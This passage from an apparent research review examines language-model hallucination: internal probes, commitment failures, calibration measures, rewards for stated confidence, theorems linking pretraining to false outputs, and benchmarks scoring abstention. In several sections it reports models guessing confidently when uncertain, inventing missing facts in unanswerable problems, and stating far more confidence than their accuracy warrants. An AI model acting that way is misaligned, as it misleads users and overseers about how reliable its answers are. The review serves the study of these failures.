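Under these controls, two trained probes still scored about 0.91 on HaluBench, where the wording score was at chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to source documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. However, the wording score measures word overlap and involves no training, so a classifier trained on the text of the answers would be a fairer comparison for a trained probe.

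Length is another possible shortcut. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detects them as well as more complex methods. In *Grounding Probes*, by contrast, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, and comparing answers of similar length lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.881.

Researchers can also probe a model before it states its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with models that pass text through the same layers several times. In 412 replies that had not stated an answer within their first 48 tokens, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple text features. But only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, and across different questions the probe did no better than the best reader of the visible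 text.

### How much hidden knowledge remains

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already present in the output logits. This fits some earlier findings. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, for example, a bias towards one reply accounted for about half of the probe's advantage.

A shifted threshold does not explain the 40% gap Gekhman and colleagues measured between internal and external scores, because raising every candidate's margin equally does not change their ranking. Their probe also ranked the candidates better than the model's own verdicts did, which are close to the YES–NO margin. Model size cannot explain the difference either, because Gekhman and colleagues' models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the largest model Villuri and colleagues tested had 8 billion.

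The difference between the tasks is a more likely reason. In the logic task, the prompt supplies everything the model needs, and the proposed conclusion is either valid or not. Gekhman and colleagues asked about obscure facts that the model had to retrieve. The logic results are a good reason to compare every probe with the margin, but they don't show that the margin would match the probe on natural questions. The probe's advantage on the logic task shrank from 0.076 at 0.6B parameters to 0.008 at 8B, but nobody has shown that this trend continues in larger models or holds for stored facts.

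The threshold account also does not apply directly to open questions. When a model names a city, it chooses among thousands of tokens, so adjusting a single threshold cannot correct its choices.

### A right answer with several spellings

On open questions, the right answer can lose because the model divides its probability among different ways of writing it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measure this by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the answer:

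*P*(concept) = Σ *P*(*v*), summed over every token *v* that begins an accepted form

In their example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, which with a few rarer forms add up to 0.501. The token "Mos", as in "Moscow", has a probability of 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the most probable single token, so it picks "Mos", although the tokens for the right answer are more probable in total.

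Yeom and colleagues call an error a "commitment failure" if the right concept has a probability of at least 0.2 when the model begins its answer. They tested nine instruction-tuned models and their base versions on 3,000 short general-knowledge questions. These are the results for six of the tuned models:

| Tuned model | Accuracy | Commitment failures, share of errors | Wrong first token, share of errors |
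|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% |

Commitment failures make up a growing share of errors partly because other errors fell, from 2,158 in the smallest Llama model to 879 in the largest. But the number of commitment failures also rose, from 401 to 780. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more knowledge and also fail more often to output it.

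### Whether these models know the answer

A probability of 0.2 is a low threshold for knowledge. A model that gives each of five cities 20% would meet it, whichever city is right. If the model's probabilities are accurate, it should also be wrong about 70% of the time when it gives the right concept a probability of 0.3.

The figures for the tuned Qwen3.5 9B let us check how many commitment failures are of this kind. Yeom and colleagues describe the figures as covering only errors, but the counts add up to the model's 667 commitment failures plus its 840 correct answers. The last column gives the error rate expected if the probability at the middle of each band were accurate.

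| Probability of the right concept | Answers | Wrong | Expected to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 252 | 75% | 70% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 212 | 59% | 50% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 203 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 840 | 31% | 10% |

By this estimate, ordinary uncertainty would produce about 430 of the 667 failures. The rest are mostly in the top band, where the model's confidence in the right answer seems high but it still answers wrongly in almost a third of cases.

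In most of those cases, the model can't have chosen another first token, since little probability is left for one. They arise because the measure uses only the first token's probability. If the answer is Adam Smith, all the probability of "Adam" counts towards him, even if the model was going to write "Adam Levine" from the start. In about 80% of all commitment failures, the model begins with a token that fits the right answer and then continues to a wrong one. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that in these cases the measure doesn't distinguish belief in the right answer from a plan to write a different phrase.

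Some of these errors may be correct replies that were marked wrong. Yeom and colleagues mark a reply as wrong if its text does not match any accepted answer. In the two largest tuned models, about 80% of the failures that begin correctly also have a second token that fits an accepted answer. Their example is "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington". The usual form of this rule counts a reply as correct if it contains an accepted answer, so this example would not be an error. Correct replies in an unlisted spelling would still count as errors. Grading a sample by hand would show how often correct replies are marked wrong.

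In the stricter category of failures, the first token fits no accepted form of the answer. These failures make up between 2.9% and 10.2% of the tuned models' errors. Yeom and colleagues compared such failures in Qwen3.5 9B with correct answers, where the concept probability was at least 0.2 in both groups. The most probable spelling of the right answer averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. The right answer was also much less likely overall in the failures, as the paper's appendix gives total probabilities of about 0.26 and 0.79. These totals contradict the paper's interpretation that the same total probability was spread more thinly.

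Competition between spellings, as in the Saint Basil's Cathedral example, is a minor cause of selection failures. In the tuned Qwen2.5 72B's typical selection failure, nearly all the right answer's probability is on one spelling, and the wrong token is 1.65 times as likely as all spellings of the right answer combined. Pooling the spellings before choosing corrected only 1.8% of this model's selection failures and 2.4% of the tuned Llama 70B's. For the base versions, the figures were 6.7% and 5.7%.

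The paper is also inconsistent about longer answers. When Qwen3.5 9B answered in full sentences, the main text reports that the right concept had an average probability of 0.77 at the deciding token even when the answer was wrong, but an appendix reports a probability near zero for the same kind of test. The evidence for commitment failures therefore rests on the short answers. In those, large models often give a right answer substantial probability while favouring a wrong one. They would do the same if they were uncertain, so this does not show that they had settled on the right answer internally.

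### A right value that stays readable

Better evidence for a faulty readout comes from a task in which the prompt states the answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that set KEY1 to "apple" and, after some filler text, KEY2 to "banana". More filler followed, then a question about the value of KEY1. The filler contained the competing word twelve times. There were about 50 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

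The researchers separate two kinds of error. In a gating error, the model outputs something that isn't one of the possible words, such as a punctuation mark. In a binding error, it outputs the wrong word. The base version of Qwen2.5 3B answered 20% of the questions correctly with 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, and 64% of its errors were binding errors. A linear probe recovered the right word in 74% of these binding errors. With 512 tokens, the model got every question wrong, but the probe still recovered the right word in 39% of the binding errors.

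Karim and colleagues took these readings from the final layer at the last token, the state from which the model produces its answer. This avoids the main problem with probes that read a state only after someone has supplied a candidate answer. The probe also could not have relied on the subject's familiarity, because the researchers assigned the words arbitrarily. At a middle layer, however, the probe recovered the right word in only 8% of the errors at the shorter distance, so the word became readable at the last token only late in the computation.

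The comparison lacks the baseline that Villuri and colleagues recommend. The right word may have had the second-highest logit, behind the word that the filler repeated. A researcher could test this by discarding the model's answer and taking its next choice. If that choice were right as often as the probe, the right word would already be visible in the logits, slightly below the wrong one, and these errors would not be cases of a hidden answer.

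To find out which parts of the model cause the errors, the researchers paired each prompt with an easier version whose filler was random and contained no decoys. They recorded the output of individual components on the easier prompt and inserted it into the run on the harder one. Inserting the output of certain late attention layers moved the logits towards the right word. The largest effect, in Gemma 2 2B, closed 36% of the gap between the two runs. Inserting the output of late feed-forward layers, which process each token's state separately, often moved the logits away from the right word. In those cases the layer's original output was better for the right word than its replacement, so the researchers' conclusion that these layers corrupt the answer doesn't follow.

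At a distance of 1,024 tokens, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can do the task when the evidence is close to the question. But each repetition supplies the evidence again, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had retained it.

These results come from artificial prompts with many decoys. On a more natural task based on notes, distance had no such effect. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 43% both with no filler and with 2,048 tokens of it, and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 33% to 82%. The experiments also tested information in the prompt, so they do not show that a model that gives the wrong city for a composer's death has the right city in its final state.

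### What instruction tuning changes

Yeom and colleagues attribute the failures they found largely to instruction tuning, which makes large models favor one token more strongly, even when it is wrong. When tuned models start an answer with the wrong token, the probability of that token rises with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models of the same families, it stays at about 0.3.

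But making a model more decisive does not by itself change which answer it ranks highest. In the earlier example, Vienna's logit was 0.8 higher than Bergen's, which gave Vienna a probability of 69%. If tuning doubled every difference between logits, Vienna's probability would rise to 83%, but greedy decoding would choose Vienna either way. Bergen would appear less often only under random sampling.

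The results for base models are consistent with this. Commitment failures account for 42% of errors in the base Qwen2.5 72B and 41% in the tuned version, and for 40% and 47% in Llama 3.1 70B. The comparison depends on the minimum value that counts as a commitment failure. With a minimum of 0.1, the base Qwen model has more of these failures than the tuned one (55% against 44%), but with a minimum of 0.4, it has fewer (27% against 36%). This pattern would be expected if tuning pushed probabilities towards the extremes without creating a new kind of error.

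We can learn little from comparing the smaller Qwen models with their base versions. The 2B, 4B and 9B base models each answered at most 3% of the questions correctly, and they often began with a line break where the tuned versions began with an answer. The probability of the right concept at the first token therefore mostly reflects whether the model has started to answer.

Villuri and colleagues found that the shifted threshold existed before instruction tuning. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES almost every time, with an offset of +2.6σ, and its margin had an AUROC of 0.91. The base 4B model had almost no offset and was 91.4% accurate. The tuned 0.6B model's larger offset doesn't show that tuning made the problem worse, because the researchers used different prompt formats for the base and tuned versions.

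Karim and colleagues directly compared the base and tuned versions of only one model, Qwen2.5 3B. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, the base version ranked the right word above the other candidates in 16% of cases and the tuned version in 36%. When the researchers gave one key several values in turn and asked for the first, tuning made little difference (4.5% for the base version and 5.9% for the tuned one).

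Laubrock tested the effect more broadly, with six base models and their tuned versions. When the models judged whether a human or an AI had written a German text, tuning lowered the sensitivity of their answers by 0.34 standard deviations on average, although probes still separated the human and AI texts well. Tuning instead improved their answers when they judged whether negated statements were true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it until tuning corrected them.

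A change in how a model turns its representations into answers can begin long before the last layer. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. In the two models he could study stage by stage, he traced the loss in authorship judgments to the early layers. The improvement on negated statements came from the middle layers.

Laubrock added only 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments about news texts to a model's instruction-tuning data, and this was enough to determine how its answers changed. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it tended to label human writing as AI and AI writing as human. Its answers on chats followed those of a probe that Laubrock had trained on the base model's hidden states for news texts, so the model had learned to use a feature that distinguishes human from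 AI writing in the news but indicates the opposite in chats.

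## Calibration and the reward for guessing

Suppose a model gives "Bergen" a 40% probability and every other city less. "Bergen" is its best choice if it has to answer, but if the model is well calibrated, about 60% of the answers it gives at that probability will be false. The probability is accurate, so these errors come from the failure to abstain. Another model might assign 95% to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Its probabilities are too high, and a rule such as "abstain below 75%" would not prevent any of these errors.

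Calibration separates the two cases only across many answers. A single false answer given with 95% confidence can't distinguish them, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on about 1 in 20 answers at that level. Calibration also doesn't explain why a model's confidence is too high, since a strong false association and a tendency to state high numbers can produce the same figures.

### Expected calibration error

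The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

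| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 40% | 20 (40%) | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 30 | 70% | 18 (60%) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| High | 20 | 95% | 14 (70%) | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.08. Of the 48 false answers, 30 are in the low-confidence bin, which adds nothing to the ECE. The high-confidence bin contains only six false answers but adds the most, because a calibrated model would have made one error there.

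A low ECE doesn't mean the confidence figures are useful. If the same model assigned 52% to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the more extreme case of a model that always answers falsely and always states 0% confidence, and so has no calibration error. They conclude that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination, by which they mean plausible, confident falsehoods.

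### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

The confidence value in these formulas can come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, how often the model repeats an answer, or a number the model writes. These three values can differ for the same answer.

Token probabilities require no extra computation, but they can be misleading when a model reasons before it answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a model typically settles on an answer during its reasoning. When it then writes the answer, it gives those tokens probabilities close to 1, even if its reasoning was uncertain.

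To measure agreement, researchers ask the same question several times and compare the replies. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed a measure called semantic entropy in 2023, which allows for different wordings of the same answer. It groups the replies by meaning and computes

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of replies in group *c*. Suppose a model answers ten times, with four replies that mean Bergen (some of them "Bergen, Norway"), three that mean Vienna and three that mean Oslo. The entropy is about 1.57 bits. If all ten replies mean the same city, it is zero.

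High entropy is a good warning that a model is guessing. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that change from one attempt to the next. (Liu and colleagues used the word in a different sense.)

Entropy cannot detect a false answer that the model gives consistently, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups of answers, not which group is correct. When the tuned Mistral model in the study by Orgad and colleagues answered "Caerleon" 29 times out of 30, its entropy was about 0.21 bits, the same as if it had given the correct answer, "Blaenavon", 29 times. More samples would only estimate the same low entropy more precisely. This pattern can result from a false association, a widely repeated misconception, or a fact that the model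 consistently fails to recall.

A model's stated confidence can in principle draw on anything in its hidden states, but it is generated text, so it depends on what the model learned to write in that position. Damani and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found stated confidence too high, including in reasoning models, where longer reasoning sometimes made the overconfidence worse.

### How further training changes calibration

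Early results suggested that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability that it labels a proposed answer "true". Kalai and colleagues cite that work and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as evidence that pretrained models are calibrated in this sense. Damani and colleagues cite the GPT-4 report as evidence that later reinforcement learning often worsens calibration.

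In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers of reasoning models commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the resulting incentive to guess when uncertain as a key limitation of this training.

Damani and colleagues added a term for calibration. Their model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

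*R* = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in weather forecasting. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward works out as *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model therefore earns most by stating *q* = *p* and by choosing the answer with the highest *p*. For the answer "Bergen" with a 40% chance of being right, stating 40% earns 0.16 on average, while stating 95% earns −0.14. Under the ordinary reward, both earn 0.4.

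Some penalties for bad confidence estimates can make a deliberately false answer score higher than an honest attempt. Under the logarithmic score, another standard choice, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 40% would earn about −0.27 on average, whereas a deliberately false answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably scaled penalty with a finite maximum avoids this problem.

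They trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require combining two passages, and removed one or both of the needed passages from two thirds of the questions. They then tested it on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets:

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
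| Right/wrong reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right/wrong reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Right/wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training with the right/wrong reward, the model's ECE equals its error rate, at 0.37 on the trained task and 0.46 on the other datasets, and its AUROC is 0.50. A model that always stated almost 100% confidence would produce the same figures. ECE on the trained task fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because more of the answers were right, so only the results on the other datasets support the claim that this reward makes calibration worse.

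The same model's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72. Almost all of them were too high, but their ranking carried information that the model's stated confidence lacked. The model may therefore still have had some internal sign of its errors, even though its stated confidence was too high.

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task, with little loss of accuracy. But the comparison with the right/wrong reward exaggerates its advantage, because the right/wrong model was not trained to state its confidence. The separate classifier, a second copy of Qwen trained to predict whether the first is right, is a fairer comparison, and its ECE was close to that of the calibration-reward model. Asking the right/wrong model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number hardly helped (its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34), so the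 improvement came mostly from the reward. On other datasets, the calibration-reward model's ECE was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes assigned confidences totalling more than 100% to contradictory answers.

Other researchers have tried similar rewards. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a betting game in which a confident answer wins a lot if correct and loses a lot if false. *RL-ARC* (2026) rewards the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

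A model with perfectly calibrated confidence may still answer when it shouldn't. In Damani and colleagues' scheme, the average reward for honestly reporting confidence in an answer is *p*², where *p* is the chance that the answer is right. This is above zero whenever the answer has any chance of being right. If abstaining earns nothing, the model therefore maximizes its reward by answering every question and reporting low confidence in doubtful answers. The model then no longer misrepresents how reliable its answers are, but the user or a separate rule must still reject the doubtful ones.

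### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can learn to generate falsehoods even from training text that contains none. They reduce the problem of generating true statements to that of recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It counts as accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

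rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

The proof treats the two kinds of test error separately. If the model accepts a falsehood, it generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so accepting one adds at least twice as much to the rate of false outputs as to the test error. If the model rejects valid statements, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so their total probability is at most |*V*|/|*E*|. But when δ is small, the model gives all rejected statements together about as much probability as the training distribution does, so any of that probability above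 |*V*|/|*E*| must go to falsehoods.

For example, suppose a model was not trained on a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the cut-off, so the model rejects the true date along with the others. Its test error is 50%, and δ is zero. By the theorem, the rate of false outputs is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date is wrong.

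Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. They show that pretraining tends to produce it, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would predict the training text better. This kind of calibration concerns how often statements occur in text, not how often the model's answers are right. A model that outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text would have a large δ and could still have an ECE of zero. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model with accurate confidence must give false answers.

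### The bound from facts seen only once

A second theorem covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. Apart from small corrections, a pretrained model's rate of false statements about such facts is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should give false birthdays at least 20% of the time.

Facts seen only once in the training data matter because they indicate how many others are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample of text belong to people who appear only once, then about a fifth of new mentions will probably concern people who did not appear at all. A model that names birthdays as often as the text does will have to guess those people's birthdays. These errors do not depend on the model forgetting facts it has seen once. To show that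 the bound is nearly tight, the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a model that memorises every fact in the training data, including those seen once, and makes errors only about people whose birthdays the data never gave.

The corrections can be large in small samples. One is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. It lowers a 20% bound by about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million. The theorem also assumes that the training data resemble the questions users ask and that there is only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail, and they cite a study by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely supports the predicted relationship.

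Many false outputs have other causes. Authors and publishers mention books and articles repeatedly, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. In the earlier version of their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they report that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". They attribute the error to tokens, which hide individual letters from the model. The bound also does little to explain the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found.

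### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain on questions it still guesses on after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages abstaining. A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives zero to both a false answer and "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

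"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and its instructions could still rate an abstention below an answer with factual errors. Developers choose data, training methods and models partly by such scores, so models that guess have an advantage.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, despite its much higher rate of false answers.

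A penalty for false answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a false answer −*L*. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for *L*, which gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

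For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so it is worth giving. The average score is 0 at 75% and −1.4 at 40%. Giving 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for a false answer creates the same incentive.

The penalty only helps a model that can estimate *p* accurately. If the model puts its chance of being right at 95% when it is really 40%, answering will appear to gain 0.8 on average but will actually lose 1.4.

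### What happened when the prompt stated the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state their scoring rule in the prompt. In February 2026, they tested four commercial models on SimpleQA, with and without such a statement. They also tested a way of reducing false answers in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

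When no rule was stated, this check reduced the number of correct answers as well as false ones. The shares of false answers in the table are derived from the published scores, since with a penalty of 1 for each false answer, the score equals the share of correct answers minus the share of false answers.

| Model | Correct | False | Correct, with check | False, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
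| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the agreement check for all four models. About a third of the false answers passed the check in three of the models, and about two thirds passed in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already abstained on about a third of the questions without the check, so its remaining errors may have been the more consistent ones. Comparing only two answers is a weak test, since a false answer that a model gives 60% of the time will appear twice in a row in 36% of attempts. More samples would catch some of these errors, but not those that a model repeats nearly every time.

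When the prompt stated the rule, scores with a penalty of 1 rose, and the check raised them further:

| Model | Rule unstated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With one exception, the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose through 50%, 75% and 90%, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were correct, although the prompt made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models could also have failed to apply the rule, because a model with accurate confidence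 would get the same score if it ignored the threshold.

Calibration is also poor on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Kalai and colleagues report calibration errors above 70% for most models on a leaderboard they consulted in mid-2025. All the models were then below 30% accuracy, so routinely stating about 95% confidence would be enough to explain errors this large.

The experiment shows that models can adjust how often they abstain when a prompt states the penalty for errors. It does not show that accuracy scores caused their guessing. Showing that would require training the same model under different scoring rules. Damani and colleagues come closest to such a test, but neither of the rewards they compared favours abstaining.

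On this theory, a false birthday has two causes. Pretraining doesn't teach the model to distinguish the true date from 364 others, which is a fault in what it represents. Scoring then favours models that give a definite date despite this uncertainty, which is a fault in the decision to answer. The second explanation assumes the model has a usable sign that it lacks the fact. The theorems don't establish this, because they concern the probabilities of statements and not the contents of hidden states.

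### Whether the fault is architectural

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, deny that models have any such sign. They argue that the fault lies in the transformer, the attention-based design of most current language models, and that changing incentives cannot remove it. In their view, a transformer must always continue the text, so it cannot withhold an answer. Its probabilities reflect how densely the training text covers a topic, not knowledge or ignorance. "I don't know" is therefore just another phrase, which the model produces in contexts like those where the phrase appeared in training.

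As evidence, they cite their Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks each answer against a structured database and forces an abstention if it can't confirm the answer. It let no false answers through on questions about philosophers and American rivers. The design guarantees this if the database is correct, and a filter that blocked every answer would do the same. The result shows that an external check can work, but not that the model lacks internal signs of error.

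A transformer has to output tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know", as they were for most of GPT-5-mini's replies on SimpleQA. Figures from Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model tended to abstain on questions it was more likely to get wrong. When it was free to abstain, about 43% of the answers it gave were correct. When the prompt told it to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points in accuracy, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right.

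Evidence from inside other models supports the same conclusion, including the signals for unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found and the token probabilities in Damani and colleagues' experiment. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that this evidence merely reflects how much text the model has seen about a subject. They may be largely right, since Cheang and colleagues could detect many errors from Wikipedia page views alone. But a familiarity signal still makes abstaining useful wherever it predicts false answers, and training can reward a model for acting on it.

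Their objection is stronger for false associations. Cheang and colleagues had little success training a model to refuse questions that lead to such errors, and a reward for abstaining would probably have the same problem. An external source may be the only reliable check on these errors.

The two sides also agree on more than the dispute suggests. The pretraining theorems would apply to designs other than the transformer, so Kalai and colleagues do not attribute every error to incentives. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their work, accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. It argues that hallucinations are still not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. This argument holds for errors that come with uncertainty, but not for false answers that a model gives consistently and with high confidence.

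## Why a model answers when it should abstain

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some sign that it can't answer, and that sign has to affect its output. Benchmarks measure how often models abstain when they should, but don't show which of these two steps fails. Researchers study models' internal components to find out.

### How often models abstain on questions without an answer

In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. They counted a reply as an abstention if it avoided a definitive answer, for example by admitting ignorance or pointing out a problem with the question. Their main measure is recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have.

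Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, because Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall. A small language model identified the abstentions and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to establish large differences between datasets but not small ones between models.

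Researchers compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from and found that reasoning training made them worse at abstaining. Recall, the share of questions warranting abstention on which a model abstains, fell by 24% on average. It fell even on mathematics and science problems, the main focus of reasoning training. The researchers made these problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the problem. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems but not its abstention, which got worse on one dataset.

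Two pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025 are limited evidence for a general claim about reasoning, but a separate comparison of successive training stages gives similar evidence. Training the Tülu 3 models to imitate example replies, and then on preferences between replies, improved abstention in most situations. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made it worse. This fits the argument that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing.

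The reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their intermediate text than in their final answers. Liu and colleagues, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, likewise conclude that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain. Uncertain wording alone is weak evidence that a model makes this distinction. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted such wording as abstention, the models also appeared to abstain on more of the questions they should have answered. The s1 model learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, which it may do whether or not a problem has a solution.

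### How often models guess at facts they don't know

Most factual questions have an answer, and a model should abstain only if it doesn't know it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an automated agent to generate 6,000 difficult questions on 42 professional and academic topics from authoritative sources. Their prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. With *c* correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect answers, and *a* abstentions, they calculate

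net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is therefore the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, not by the number of answers it gave. Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, introduced a new version in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. The table gives results from both versions. Figures marked "≈" are calculated from the published ones.

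| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | ≈22% | 26% | ≈−6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 |

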